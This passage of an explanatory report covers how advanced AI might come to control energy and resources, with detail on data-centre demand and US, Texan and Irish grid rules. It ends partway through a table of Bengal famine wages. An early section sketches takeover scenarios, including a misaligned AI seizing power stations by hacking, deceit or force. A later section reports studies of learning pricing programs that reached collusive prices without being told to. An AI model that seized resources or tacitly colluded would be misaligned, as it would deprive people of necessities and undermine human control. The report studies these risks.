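# Control of energy and resources by advanced AI, and what it would mean for human access and political power

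## What would it mean for AI to control energy and resources?

People get their electricity, fuel and food through markets, property and public rules. The prospect of very capable artificial intelligence raises the question of who would decide how much energy people get if AI systems, or a few people in command of them, owned the supply, ran it, or outbid everyone else for it. Writers on the subject usually mean *advanced AI*, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, including running firms and, with robots, mining, building and manufacturing. No such system exists yet, so claims about what one would do with power stations and farmland rest on theory and analogy, while statistical agencies measure the world's present energy use every year.

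AI control of energy and resources raises two separate worries, that people might not have enough energy and that they might have enough but no say in its supply. *Access* means a person's actual ability to obtain energy and goods, whether through income, ownership, law or gift. A gift is the easiest of these to withdraw. A family that lives on a generous allowance from a machine-run utility is warm and fed only as long as the utility keeps up the allowance.

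### Joules, watts and watt-hours

A joule is an amount of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. Joules are like litres of water in a tank, and watts are like litres per minute through a tap. Electricity bills use kilowatt-hours, which sound like a rate but are an amount of energy. A 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, in an hour. Figures for whole countries use larger units. A gigawatt is a billion watts, a terawatt is a trillion watts, and an exajoule is a billion billion joules, or about 278 terawatt-hours.

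To turn a yearly amount into an average rate, divide by the 8,760 hours in a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is 485,000 gigawatt-hours, so:

485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 55 GW

The average draw is much lower than the capacity, which is the most that the equipment could draw at one moment. Headlines about AI's electricity use tend to quote capacity. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for capacity as about 120 gigawatts. That figure is higher than the average partly because of its later date, and partly because operators fill new halls with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they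 need at first.

### From one body to the whole world

An adult who eats 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 100 watts. Keeping that adult housed, clean, educated and in touch with other people takes several times more, and two research groups have estimated how much.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) lists what a decent life requires in material terms, including 15 square metres of floor space per person, 50 litres of water a day, a fridge and a laptop for each household of four, schools, hospitals, and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. The researchers multiplied each item by the energy that the most efficient technology would need to provide it. The total came to 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or 149 exajoules for everyone alive in 2050. This estimate rests on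 very ambitious assumptions, including that the world replaces its entire housing stock with advanced new buildings. When the same model allowed for more consumption and less advanced technology, the figure rose to about 40 gigajoules, and the researchers considered even that version ambitious.

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, assumed today's technology and estimated a need of about 17 gigajoules per person a year, or 156 exajoules in total. The two totals are close partly because Kikstra and colleagues also assumed less travel, which offsets some of the difference in technology, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The need per person ranges from about 9 gigajoules in South Asia to 36 in North America because of differences in climate, diet and how far people must travel by car. These figures exclude a one-time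 need of roughly 290 exajoules to build the missing houses, railways and pipes.

| For one person | Gigajoules a year | Average watts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for the body | about 3 | about 100 | Dietary requirement |
| Palaeolithic forager, food and firewood | about 5 | about 160 | Historical estimate |
| Decent living, best technology | 15.3 | 485 | Model result, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues |
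| Decent living, present technology | about 17 | about 540 | Model result, Kikstra and colleagues |
| Decent living, more consumption and less advanced technology | about 40 | about 1,270 | Model result, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues |
| World average today | about 50 | about 1,600 | Derived from IEA statistics |

The last row counts *final energy*, the energy that reaches a user as petrol in the tank or electricity at the socket. World totals often count the energy in fuel before it is burned. Supply measured that way passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) explains that this overstates what people get because combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels. Final energy is roughly 430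 exajoules, based on the IEA's statement that 13 exajoules are 3 percent of it.

So a decent life for everyone would take a little over a third of the final energy the world already uses. Yet in sub-Saharan Africa, Kikstra and colleagues found, more than 60 percent of people on average fall short on over half of the measures of decent living. Some countries there use too little energy in total. Elsewhere the problem is distribution. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues put about 100 of the 119 countries they examined above the threshold, but warned that this does not show that everyone in those countries lives decently. Since people already go without where there is enough energy for everyone, anyone who argues that advanced AI would make energy abundant still has to explain who would get it.

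Data centres use little energy compared with these totals. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world's electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Data centres' 485 terawatt-hours were about 1.7 percent of that, and about 0.4 percent of final energy. The same energy would support some 114 million people at 485 watts each. Much of it goes to ordinary computing rather than AI, although consumption grew by 50 percent at AI-focused sites in 2025, against 17 percent for data centres as a whole. The IEA's report on AI and energy projected that data centres would consume 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA's more recent *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises this to 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 gigawatts, in a scenario based on governments'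 stated policies.

Demand of this size can strain a particular grid, but it cannot leave humanity short of energy. The worry is about what might happen after 2030. If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years, it would equal the world's total 2025 electricity consumption in about three decades. This calculation is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the growth will continue, and the IEA expects equipment shortages to slow it in the near term.

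### Why energy, and what else matters

Land, water, minerals and computer chips matter too. People and solar panels both need land, and its supply hardly grows however high the price. Farms, households and many cooling systems draw on the same water. Chips and electrical equipment depend on minerals, some of which come from a few producers, chiefly China.

None of these other resources is of any use without energy. Producing, storing and cooking a person's food takes about 3 gigajoules a year in the model of Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, nearly as much energy as the food itself contains. Supplying a litre of household water takes between 5 and 17 kilojoules, with the higher figures in places where water is scarce. With enough energy, people can make up for shortages of other resources by desalinating seawater, working poorer ores or lighting greenhouses. The only way to make up for a shortage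 of energy is to use it more efficiently. Efficiency has improved, but total energy use has still grown. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* notes that the world economy has grown fourteenfold since the *Statistical Review* first appeared some 75 years ago, while energy use has grown sixfold. Each joule now supports more than twice as much output as it did then.

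Whoever owns the scarcest input at a given time has the most leverage, so controlling energy does not necessarily mean controlling everything else. At present the scarcest input may well be a component. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. A firm that makes one of these parts can have more influence over the growth of AI than the owner of a power station.

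### Owning, running, buying and taking

"Control" covers at least four different relations to a resource.

*Ownership* is legal title. A household that owns its rooftop solar panels may use the electricity, sell it or switch the panels off. *Operation* means running the equipment, whoever owns it. The caretaker of a block of flats, for example, decides how hard to run the landlord's boiler. *Purchase*, in the sense that matters for AI, means outbidding others. The restaurant that pays most at a fish market gets the fish, and the other bidders go without it. *Seizure* is taking by force or deceit, as when a thief siphons petrol from a parked car.

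In practice, someone can have one of these relations to a resource without the others. A landlord who can't work the boiler, and has lost the only caretaker who can, still owns the building but can't heat it. The remedies also differ. A legislature can tax or redistribute what someone owns, and the police can pursue a thief. Control over operation is harder to recover, because somebody else has to know how to do the job. Outbidding is even harder to object to, because the buyer has done nothing wrong and the seller is happy with the sale.

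AI systems are closer to some of the four kinds of control than to others. The law recognises people, companies and states as owners, so an AI system would in practice have to hold a power station through a company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an essay on how people might lose influence without any sudden takeover, says some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. Operation is closest to current practice. Utilities already use AI to monitor grids and transformers and to catch faults early, though this falls short of deciding who gets electricity. Data centres buy large amounts of electricity, but people run the companies that sign the contracts and collect the profits.

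### Control by AI and control through AI

"AI controls the grid" can describe very different situations. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes between a group of people using AI to seize political power and AI systems seizing it themselves. He also lists a third possibility, in which AI makes the world so complicated that people can no longer steer it, without any person or AI system seizing power.

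One way to tell the first two apart is to ask whose order would reverse a decision. Suppose an AI-run grid cuts off a city. If a president ordered the cutoff and could have the electricity restored by evening, the president controls the city's supply *through* AI. This is an old kind of problem, which people have constitutions, elections and revolts to deal with. If no human order would restore the supply, the control is exercised *by* AI, and what happens next depends on the system's goals and on whether anyone can disable it. The line can blur. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour that is too fast, large and complex for them to follow, and a president who signs whatever the system recommends because checking it would take a year has only formal control.

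Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss, which apply differently to the two situations. *Domination* is being subject to someone's illegitimate control. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent life, including the ability to get food and shelter, so it covers losing access to energy. *Disenfranchisement* happens when humanity as a whole no longer influences the course of civilisation. By this last definition, a dictator who ruled the world with obedient machines would not have disenfranchised humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions, even if no one else had any say. People could also lose all influence over the future and still be well housed and well fed. Kulveit and colleagues call that *relative* disempowerment, and reserve *absolute* disempowerment for a world in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy.

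### Four scenarios

Most of the literature's fears about energy and resources fit one of four outlines.

1. A misaligned AI seizes resources. *Misaligned* AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, and more energy and machinery would help with almost any such goal. The system takes over power stations and factories by hacking, deceit or force, and people get whatever its plans happen to leave.

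2. AI-run firms outbid people. Nobody breaks the law; the firms simply earn more from a megawatt-hour or a hectare than human customers can afford to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that produces more and more while the rising price of land, energy and raw materials puts necessities out of reach.

3. A small group commands AI and energy together. The AI does what its owners tell it to do, and the same people hold the energy supply. With machines to do the work, and perhaps the policing, they have less reason than any earlier elite to care how everyone else lives.

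4. People hand over operation and cannot take it back. Utilities, firms and ministries give AI one task after another because it does each of them better or more cheaply, and those that hold back fall behind. In the end nobody remains who could run the grid without it, and the legal right to switch the system off has become a right to a blackout.

All four scenarios are conjecture, and each depends on different things going wrong. The first requires an AI system that is hostile or indifferent to people and strong enough to defeat anyone who tries to stop it. Bales takes that possibility seriously, but he guesses that AI will not seek political power and resources insatiably, and he considers the case for its becoming strong enough to bring about the most radical outcomes speculative. The second requires firms that can prosper without human customers. The third requires AI that obeys its owners,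 so making AI obedient would not prevent it. The fourth requires the least of the technology, since AI only has to be useful and people only have to be in a hurry. It could also make the first or the third easier to bring about, because a grid that only AI can run would be easier for a misaligned system, or a small group in command of an AI system, to take over.

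## Who decides today how electricity is shared, and what part does AI play?

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand every second. Someone has to decide which power stations run, who may connect, who pays, and who loses supply when there is not enough. In most countries, several bodies share these decisions, and none of them could allocate electricity alone.

PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It runs a wholesale market in which generators sell electricity to utilities, and it directs the flow of power over high-voltage lines that other companies own. It owns no power stations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve its rules. Local utilities and their state regulators decide what households pay and which streets lose power in an emergency.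 Most of PJM's current disputes over data centres are about this division of authority.

### From the connection queue to the blackout

A new power station must wait to connect while engineers study whether the existing lines can carry its output. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that US projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from request to operation. Data-centre companies typically ask for electricity within two years. PJM cannot turn these companies away. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to let PJM refuse large users it could not reliably serve, but FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. According to RTO Insider, reliability standards require PJM to identify a shortage of generation but not to fix it.

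Once power stations are connected, their owners compete to run them by submitting offers. PJM's software picks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line, and repeats the calculation every few minutes. The offer from the last plant needed sets the price. Suppose one plant offers 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, a second offers 30 at $40 and a third offers 30 at $90. With demand at 85 megawatts, the price is $40. If a data centre adds 20 megawatts of demand, the third plant has to run too, and everyone buying at the market price pays $90, including people whose own use has not changed.

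Energy sales alone may not support a plant that runs only on a few very hot or cold days. PJM therefore also pays for *capacity*, a promise to be available when demand peaks. It buys these promises at auction, priced in dollars per megawatt per day, and charges the cost to electricity suppliers according to their customers' share of the peak. For a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak, a price of $333.44 works out as:

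$333.44 × 365 days × 0.003 MW ≈ $365 a year

At $28.92, the price for the year that began in June 2024, the same household would have cost its supplier about $32.

Households rarely see either price directly. The utility adds up what it spends on energy, capacity, wires and staff, and the state regulator approves tariffs that divide the total among households, shops and industry. Dividing it takes judgement. For example, a substation that a utility builds for a data centre may also serve the town next door, and someone has to decide how much of its cost the town should pay.

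When supply runs short, PJM, the largest US grid operator, first calls on customers who are paid to cut their use. It can then lower the voltage slightly. As a last resort, it orders utilities in each area to cut a set number of megawatts, and they choose which circuits to disconnect. Utilities usually rotate the outages and try to spare hospitals. The federal government can also intervene. In October 2026, when unusual warmth coincided with planned maintenance, the Department of Energy issued a four-day emergency order. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, the order let PJM tell specific plants to run, and call on backup generators before declaring the most severe level of emergency.

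### Scarcity in PJM

Capacity prices in PJM rose more than elevenfold in three years. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimated how much of the cost was due to data centres by rerunning each auction without their existing and forecast demand.

| Year beginning in June | Price in most of PJM, dollars per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part the monitor attributes to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
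| 2024 | 28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025 | 269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | 329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | 333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

Over the last three auctions in the table, the data centres' share comes to $23.1 billion, or 49 percent. These figures come from a counterfactual, and the real effect could be smaller, because with fewer data centres some plants that stayed open might have closed and pushed the price back up. Supply also tightened for other reasons. PJM lowered its estimate of how well gas plants perform in extreme cold, and Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* puts the generation retired since 2022 at roughly 15 gigawatts. Still, PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and the American Public Power Association reports that PJM attributes 30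 of those to data centres.

The last two prices in the table are ceilings. In April 2026, FERC agreed to extend the ceiling and its accompanying floor (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026). A ceiling limits what customers pay when capacity is scarce, but it does not add generation. The July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM says it needs.

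In August 2026, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve an "Interim Resource Adequacy Service", which would have made large new electricity users cut back first in a shortage. It would have applied to sites of 50 megawatts or more that opened after 1 June 2027, and to large expansions of existing sites. According to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, a data centre could have connected without first securing enough new generation, but PJM could have called for cuts to the demand that this left uncovered before turning to the customers it pays to cut back. PJM would have told each area how many megawatts to cut, in proportion to its uncovered new demand, and left the utilities and states to apply the cuts to particular sites. Companies that brought enough new generation could have avoided these cuts.

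FERC rejected most of this on 9 October, approving only a registry of large users. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commissioners found the rest intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against large users. PJM therefore cannot single out new data centres for disconnection ahead of homes or schools. One commissioner, David Rosner, still thinks that data centres without critical functions should lose supply before ordinary customers do, but he wants state regulators to write that rule and grid operators to exhaust voluntary cuts first, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

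PJM's next proposal relies more on data centres' consent. On 16 November it asked FERC to approve a single 12-month study covering both new power stations and new large users, and new services that would let a data centre connect sooner if it accepts limits on its supply. PJM requested a date of 16 March 2027 for the new services, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* adds that the combined study would identify which grid upgrades data centres cause, so that states could bill the companies directly. A data-centre trade group has objected that combining the studies might lengthen delays.

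PJM wants to buy the missing generation in a one-off "backstop" purchase. Contracts would last up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, two-thirds above the highest price in the table. FERC accepted most of the design in September but suspended it for five months, largely because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost among areas (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*). Under PJM's amended proposal, each area would pay according to the growth of its large users, and bidding would open on 1 March 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

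How much PJM needs to buy is uncertain. After utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, analysts at the bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That is less than a tenth of the original target. Developers often ask several utilities to supply the same data centre and build it once, if at all, so some of the demand that drives today's prices may never appear. Forecasters therefore have real influence over what people pay. Consumer advocates have asked FERC to stop PJM from holding its next capacity auction in December, according to Monterose (2026), in *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*.

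### Texas and Ireland

Texas has already adopted a rule like the one FERC would not let PJM impose. Its main grid is almost entirely outside FERC's authority over wholesale markets, so the state legislature could act directly. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to users of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency cuts. The law also allows ERCOT to tell large users to switch to their backup generators or reduce demand before it resorts to blackouts, and it requires applicants to disclose whether they have filed a similar request elsewhere in Texas. Deciding who loses power first does not determine how many large users the grid can support, and in August 2026 Texas paused approvals.

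In Texas, prices do some of the rationing without anyone giving an order. The state divides much of the cost of its transmission lines according to what each large customer uses in the busiest 15 minutes of each summer month. A customer that correctly predicts those minutes and cuts back can avoid much of the charge, which then shifts to other customers. Demand in ERCOT reached a preliminary record of 91.1 gigawatts on 22 July 2026. Nieboer (2026), in *Load at Play*, thinks some large users were probably cutting back, discharging batteries or running their own generators at the time, but he doesn't estimate how many. Senate Bill 6 required the state's regulator to review the charging method.

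In Ireland, data centres have become a large part of a small electricity system. They used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the country's statistical office. By then the grid operator, EirGrid, had in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, with conditions. A new data centre must have generation or storage on site or nearby that can match its demand and that takes part in the wholesale market. After a period of adjustment, the operator must also match 80 percent of the data centre's yearly use with additional renewable generation in Ireland. Ireland thus makes bring-your-own generation a condition of connecting, whereas PJM proposed it as a way to avoid being first in line for cuts.

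### Do data centres raise household bills?

Serious studies can disagree about the effect of a new customer because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose wires and other fixed equipment cost $1 billion a year and customers use 10 terawatt-hours. The fixed cost is then 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds 2 terawatt-hours and needs no new equipment, that falls to 8.3 cents and everybody gains. If it needs another $300 million a year of equipment, the fixed cost rises to 10.8 cents, and other customers lose unless the tariff makes the data centre pay for the extra equipment.

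The best-known evidence that growing demand need not raise electricity prices comes from Wiser and colleagues (2025), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy. Their study, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, compared states between 2019 and 2024 and used regression to separate the effect of growing demand from other causes of price changes, such as fuel costs and wildfire damage. A 10 percent increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. In North Dakota, demand rose by almost 40 percent, largely because of data centres, while the price after inflation fell by around 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

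This is good evidence that growth in demand need not raise prices, but weaker evidence about data centres, because the comparison covers all growth in demand. Falling prices may also have attracted large users to some states, which would produce the same correlation. Where researchers average prices over all customers, the average can fall because large users on low tariffs buy a bigger share of the electricity, even if no household pays less. The most important limitation is the period studied. Until recently many US utilities had spare capacity, and Wiser and colleagues cautioned that the pattern might not continue once growth requires expensive new plants.

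Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (2024) found in *Data Centers in Virginia* that existing tariffs divided costs fairly between data centres and other customers. But it estimated from a model of future demand that a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation, because power plants and lines would be built faster than otherwise. The estimate depends on growth in demand that may not fully occur.

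Smaller charges can go unnoticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, reviewed transmission projects in seven PJM states and found that lines and substations connecting data centres cost more than $4 billion in 2024. Utilities could pass most of that cost on to all their customers. A 2025 study by the consultancy E3 for Amazon concluded that the company's data centres paid the utilities examined more than they cost to serve. Neither source is impartial, but both findings can be true, because a data centre can cover its costs under one utility's tariff and leave other customers to pay them under another's.

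On balance, growth in demand spreads fixed costs when a grid has spare capacity and raises prices when it doesn't. PJM now lacks spare capacity, so its customers can take little reassurance from the national results for 2019 to 2024. The monitor's $23.1 billion is a cost to suppliers, and data centres pay part of it themselves, so it does not measure an increase in household bills.

Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026, data-centre companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need. Thirty-eight companies have joined, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The American Public Power Association quotes PJM as admitting that it lacks jurisdiction to assign retail costs to individual data centres. PJM therefore cannot enforce the pledge through electricity bills, which leaves that job to the states.

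### Companies with their own power stations

"Bringing your own generation" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in who could cut off the supply.

Most often, a company signs a contract for a plant's output. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the reactor that Constellation Energy is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant will feed the public grid, and Microsoft's data centres draw from that grid, so the grid operator can still order them to use less in an emergency. The contract gives Microsoft a financial claim and some influence over which plants operate, but no physical control over where the electricity goes.

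A data centre beside a power station is a harder case, because some of the electricity never crosses the public network. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules for these arrangements unjust because they were unclear and inconsistent. FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of service. Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* explains that under one of them, a data centre reserves a fixed amount from the grid and PJM does not have to supply more. Under another, the data centre takes electricity only when the lines have room. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* notes that such a customer pays no capacity charge, because PJM need not plan any generation for it, but must install controls to limit what it draws.

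These rules address the risk that a data centre could use its own plant on most days to avoid the grid's charges, then rely on everyone else's reserves when the plant breaks down. National Law Review reports that FERC has also accepted a 50-megawatt limit on the demand customers may subtract in this way when calculating their transmission charges.

The third arrangement has no grid connection, or only a small one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis in 2024 rather than wait for the utility to supply everything. A utility cannot disconnect a site that runs entirely on its own turbines. Environmental regulators can still withdraw its permit, a court can order it to shut down, and the pipeline's owner can cut off its gas, but these measures are slower than opening a circuit breaker. Shutting the site down would also not supply any homes unless a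 line ran from its turbines to the town. Private generation therefore reduces competition for grid electricity, but without such a line the public cannot use its capacity. Where a site does have a grid connection, owning its generators does not make it fully independent, since the federal order of October 2026 applied to backup generators regardless of who owned them.

Data centres can also disconnect from the grid automatically. On 10 July 2024 a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Equipment on the line tried repeatedly to restore it, which brought the total to six faults in 82 seconds, each causing a dip in voltage. Data centres protect their computers with batteries and backup generators, and controls at some of them were set to move the whole building to backup supply after three dips within a minute and leave it there. The grid suddenly lost about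 1,500 megawatts of demand, which left it with too much supply, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, found that staff had to reconnect the buildings by hand. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* reports that 60 data centres disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours.

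It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. Dominion lost a line in the same area, and a disturbance spread far enough for sensors in Chicago to detect it (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). Early accounts put the lost demand at just over 3 gigawatts, around 3 percent of PJM's total. Howland (2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*) later gave 3.8 gigawatts and called it the largest such event in PJM's history. There was no widespread blackout. Dominion said that "the data centers’ own control systems transferred them to backup power", as quoted in The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*.

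Each control system made that choice without AI, by following a simple rule that suited its own building. Nobody had checked what would happen when dozens followed it at once. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) argues that the 2024 investigation's findings already justified mandatory standards on staying connected through a brief fault. PJM filed proposed rules of that kind in November 2026. Until such a rule takes effect, private engineers in practice decide whether these buildings stay connected during a fault, and the whole grid depends on that decision.

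### How far does AI run the grid?

PJM's dispatch program selects which power plants will run, and does so faster than any person could. Engineers specify the offers, the demand and the physical limits of the lines, and the program searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies them. Someone with the same inputs can repeat the calculation. The program is therefore unlike AI that learns its behaviour from examples. Other controls, which are faster still, adjust generators every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady, and relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. For decades, grids have used this kind of *closed-loop control*, in which a machine acts on its measurements without human approval. Learned models would be different because it is much harder to predict what they will do in new situations.

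Grid operators already use AI models routinely for forecasting. Britain's system operator uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose models use satellite images of clouds. Better forecasts let the control room keep fewer gas plants waiting in reserve. The model has no authority to start or stop a plant, but its errors affect what operators schedule, and operators will probably question it less after a year of good forecasts.

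AI that advises operators and planners is mostly at an earlier stage. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a program that uses a language model to search and summarise reports of equipment outages. The same year, PJM began working with Google and Tapestry, a grid project of Google's parent company, on AI tools to speed up the study of new power stations. In both cases, a person still approves the result. The PJM project also deserves attention because Google is helping to build tools that process the connection queue while waiting in that queue as a large customer.

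Automation is most advanced in the electricity market. The owner of a large battery makes money by charging it when electricity is cheap and selling the power when it is expensive, and in Australia prices change every five minutes. Tesla's Autobidder, which has traded for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, forecasts prices and submits bids automatically. People set the objective and the limits, and the software makes thousands of small decisions about when to buy and sell. This deployed system comes closest to the purchasing by machines described in the second of the report's four scenarios, although its profits go to human owners.

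Automated traders might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. Each program began by trying prices more or less at random, recorded the profits, and gradually favoured the most profitable prices. Although the programs could not communicate, they settled on prices that gave them roughly 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival responded with a short price war, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The threat of that response makes undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels hold together.

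Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, moved the experiment closer to electricity by having a few learning programs operate batteries. These programs also reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that the programs may have stopped experimenting before they discovered that competing harder would earn them more, rather than learned to collude. Customers would pay the higher price either way, but if this explanation is right, a regulator could improve matters by intervening while the programs learn.

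Neither experiment shows that algorithms have colluded in a real electricity market. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation needed hundreds of thousands of practice rounds in a market that never changed, whereas a real electricity market has changing weather, outages and rivals who update their software. The law may be a harder problem, because competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, and algorithms might collude without one.

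Learned models control some equipment directly. In 2018 Google let an AI system adjust the cooling in several of its data centres without a person approving each change, although operators could take back control at any time and every instruction had to pass a separate set of rules. A data centre has one owner, and the worst that could happen there is tolerable. Comparable work on transmission grids has mostly been done in simulation. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents try to keep a model grid working through overloads and line failures. No US or European transmission operator appears to have let such an agent switch real lines without human approval.

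The EU's AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The category is narrow, because the Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that directly protects the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A program that shuts down an overheating transformer might qualify, but one that places a battery's bids in the electricity market or forecasts tomorrow's demand probably would not, though either could affect many more customers.

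For now, people allocate electricity according to rules, and the recent disputes in PJM have been between regulators, utilities and companies over who writes them. If FERC rejects a plan, PJM has to draft another. But some more specific decisions are moving away from public bodies. Technology companies increasingly decide which new power stations get built and for whom, and the settings in their protection systems determine when several gigawatts disconnect from the grid. Software controls when batteries sell power and produces a growing share of the forecasts people use to make the other decisions. A public authority could still take back any of these decisions, but only if it had its own engineers and forecasts to check the companies' answers.

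## What happens to people and governments when access to energy is lost?

The disputes in PJM are about bills and potential outages lasting hours. Famines provide the best evidence of what happens when people lose something they cannot live without. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve in a place that has enough food if they have no way to get it.

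### Starving while there is food

Sen calls the goods that a person can legally obtain her *entitlement*. People in a market economy get food by growing it, buying it with what they earn or own, receiving it as a gift or inheritance, or claiming it from the state. A person's *exchange entitlement* is everything she could obtain in exchange for what she has, including her labour. If she couldn't get enough food even by exchanging everything she has, she starves unless somebody gives her charity.

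A farmer's entitlement shrinks when his crop fails. Even if no crop fails, people's entitlements can shrink because they lose their jobs or because the price of food rises faster than the price of whatever they sell. Food prices can rise just because other people are earning more. If a town's factory workers get a raise and buy more rice, the price goes up for the barber, whose customers still pay what they always paid.

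Two equally poor people can therefore face very different risks. A sharecropper receives part of the harvest, which he can eat, while a farm labourer earns money, and the amount of rice it buys can change from week to week. Sen thought that rich countries avoided famine mainly through social security. Without it, he wrote, the unemployment of 1981 would have caused widespread starvation in Britain and America.

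The same reasoning applies to electricity. A family that can no longer pay its bill may be cut off even though the power station is still working. The reasoning doesn't apply when the grid itself fails, because customers who have paid lose their supply too.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main case is the famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, but Sen used the same method and estimated around 3 million. A cyclone and a fungus had damaged the winter rice crop of 1942, and Japan's capture of Burma had ended imports from there. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund of rice (37 kilograms) rose from about 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943.

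Wages fell far behind. For the district around Bolpur, in the west of the province, Sen found farm log books that recorded an unskilled man's daily pay. Dividing the pay by the local price gives the rice that a day's work would buy:

| Month | Daily wage, rupees | Price of a seer (0.93 kg) of rice, rupees | Rice for a day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.9 kg |
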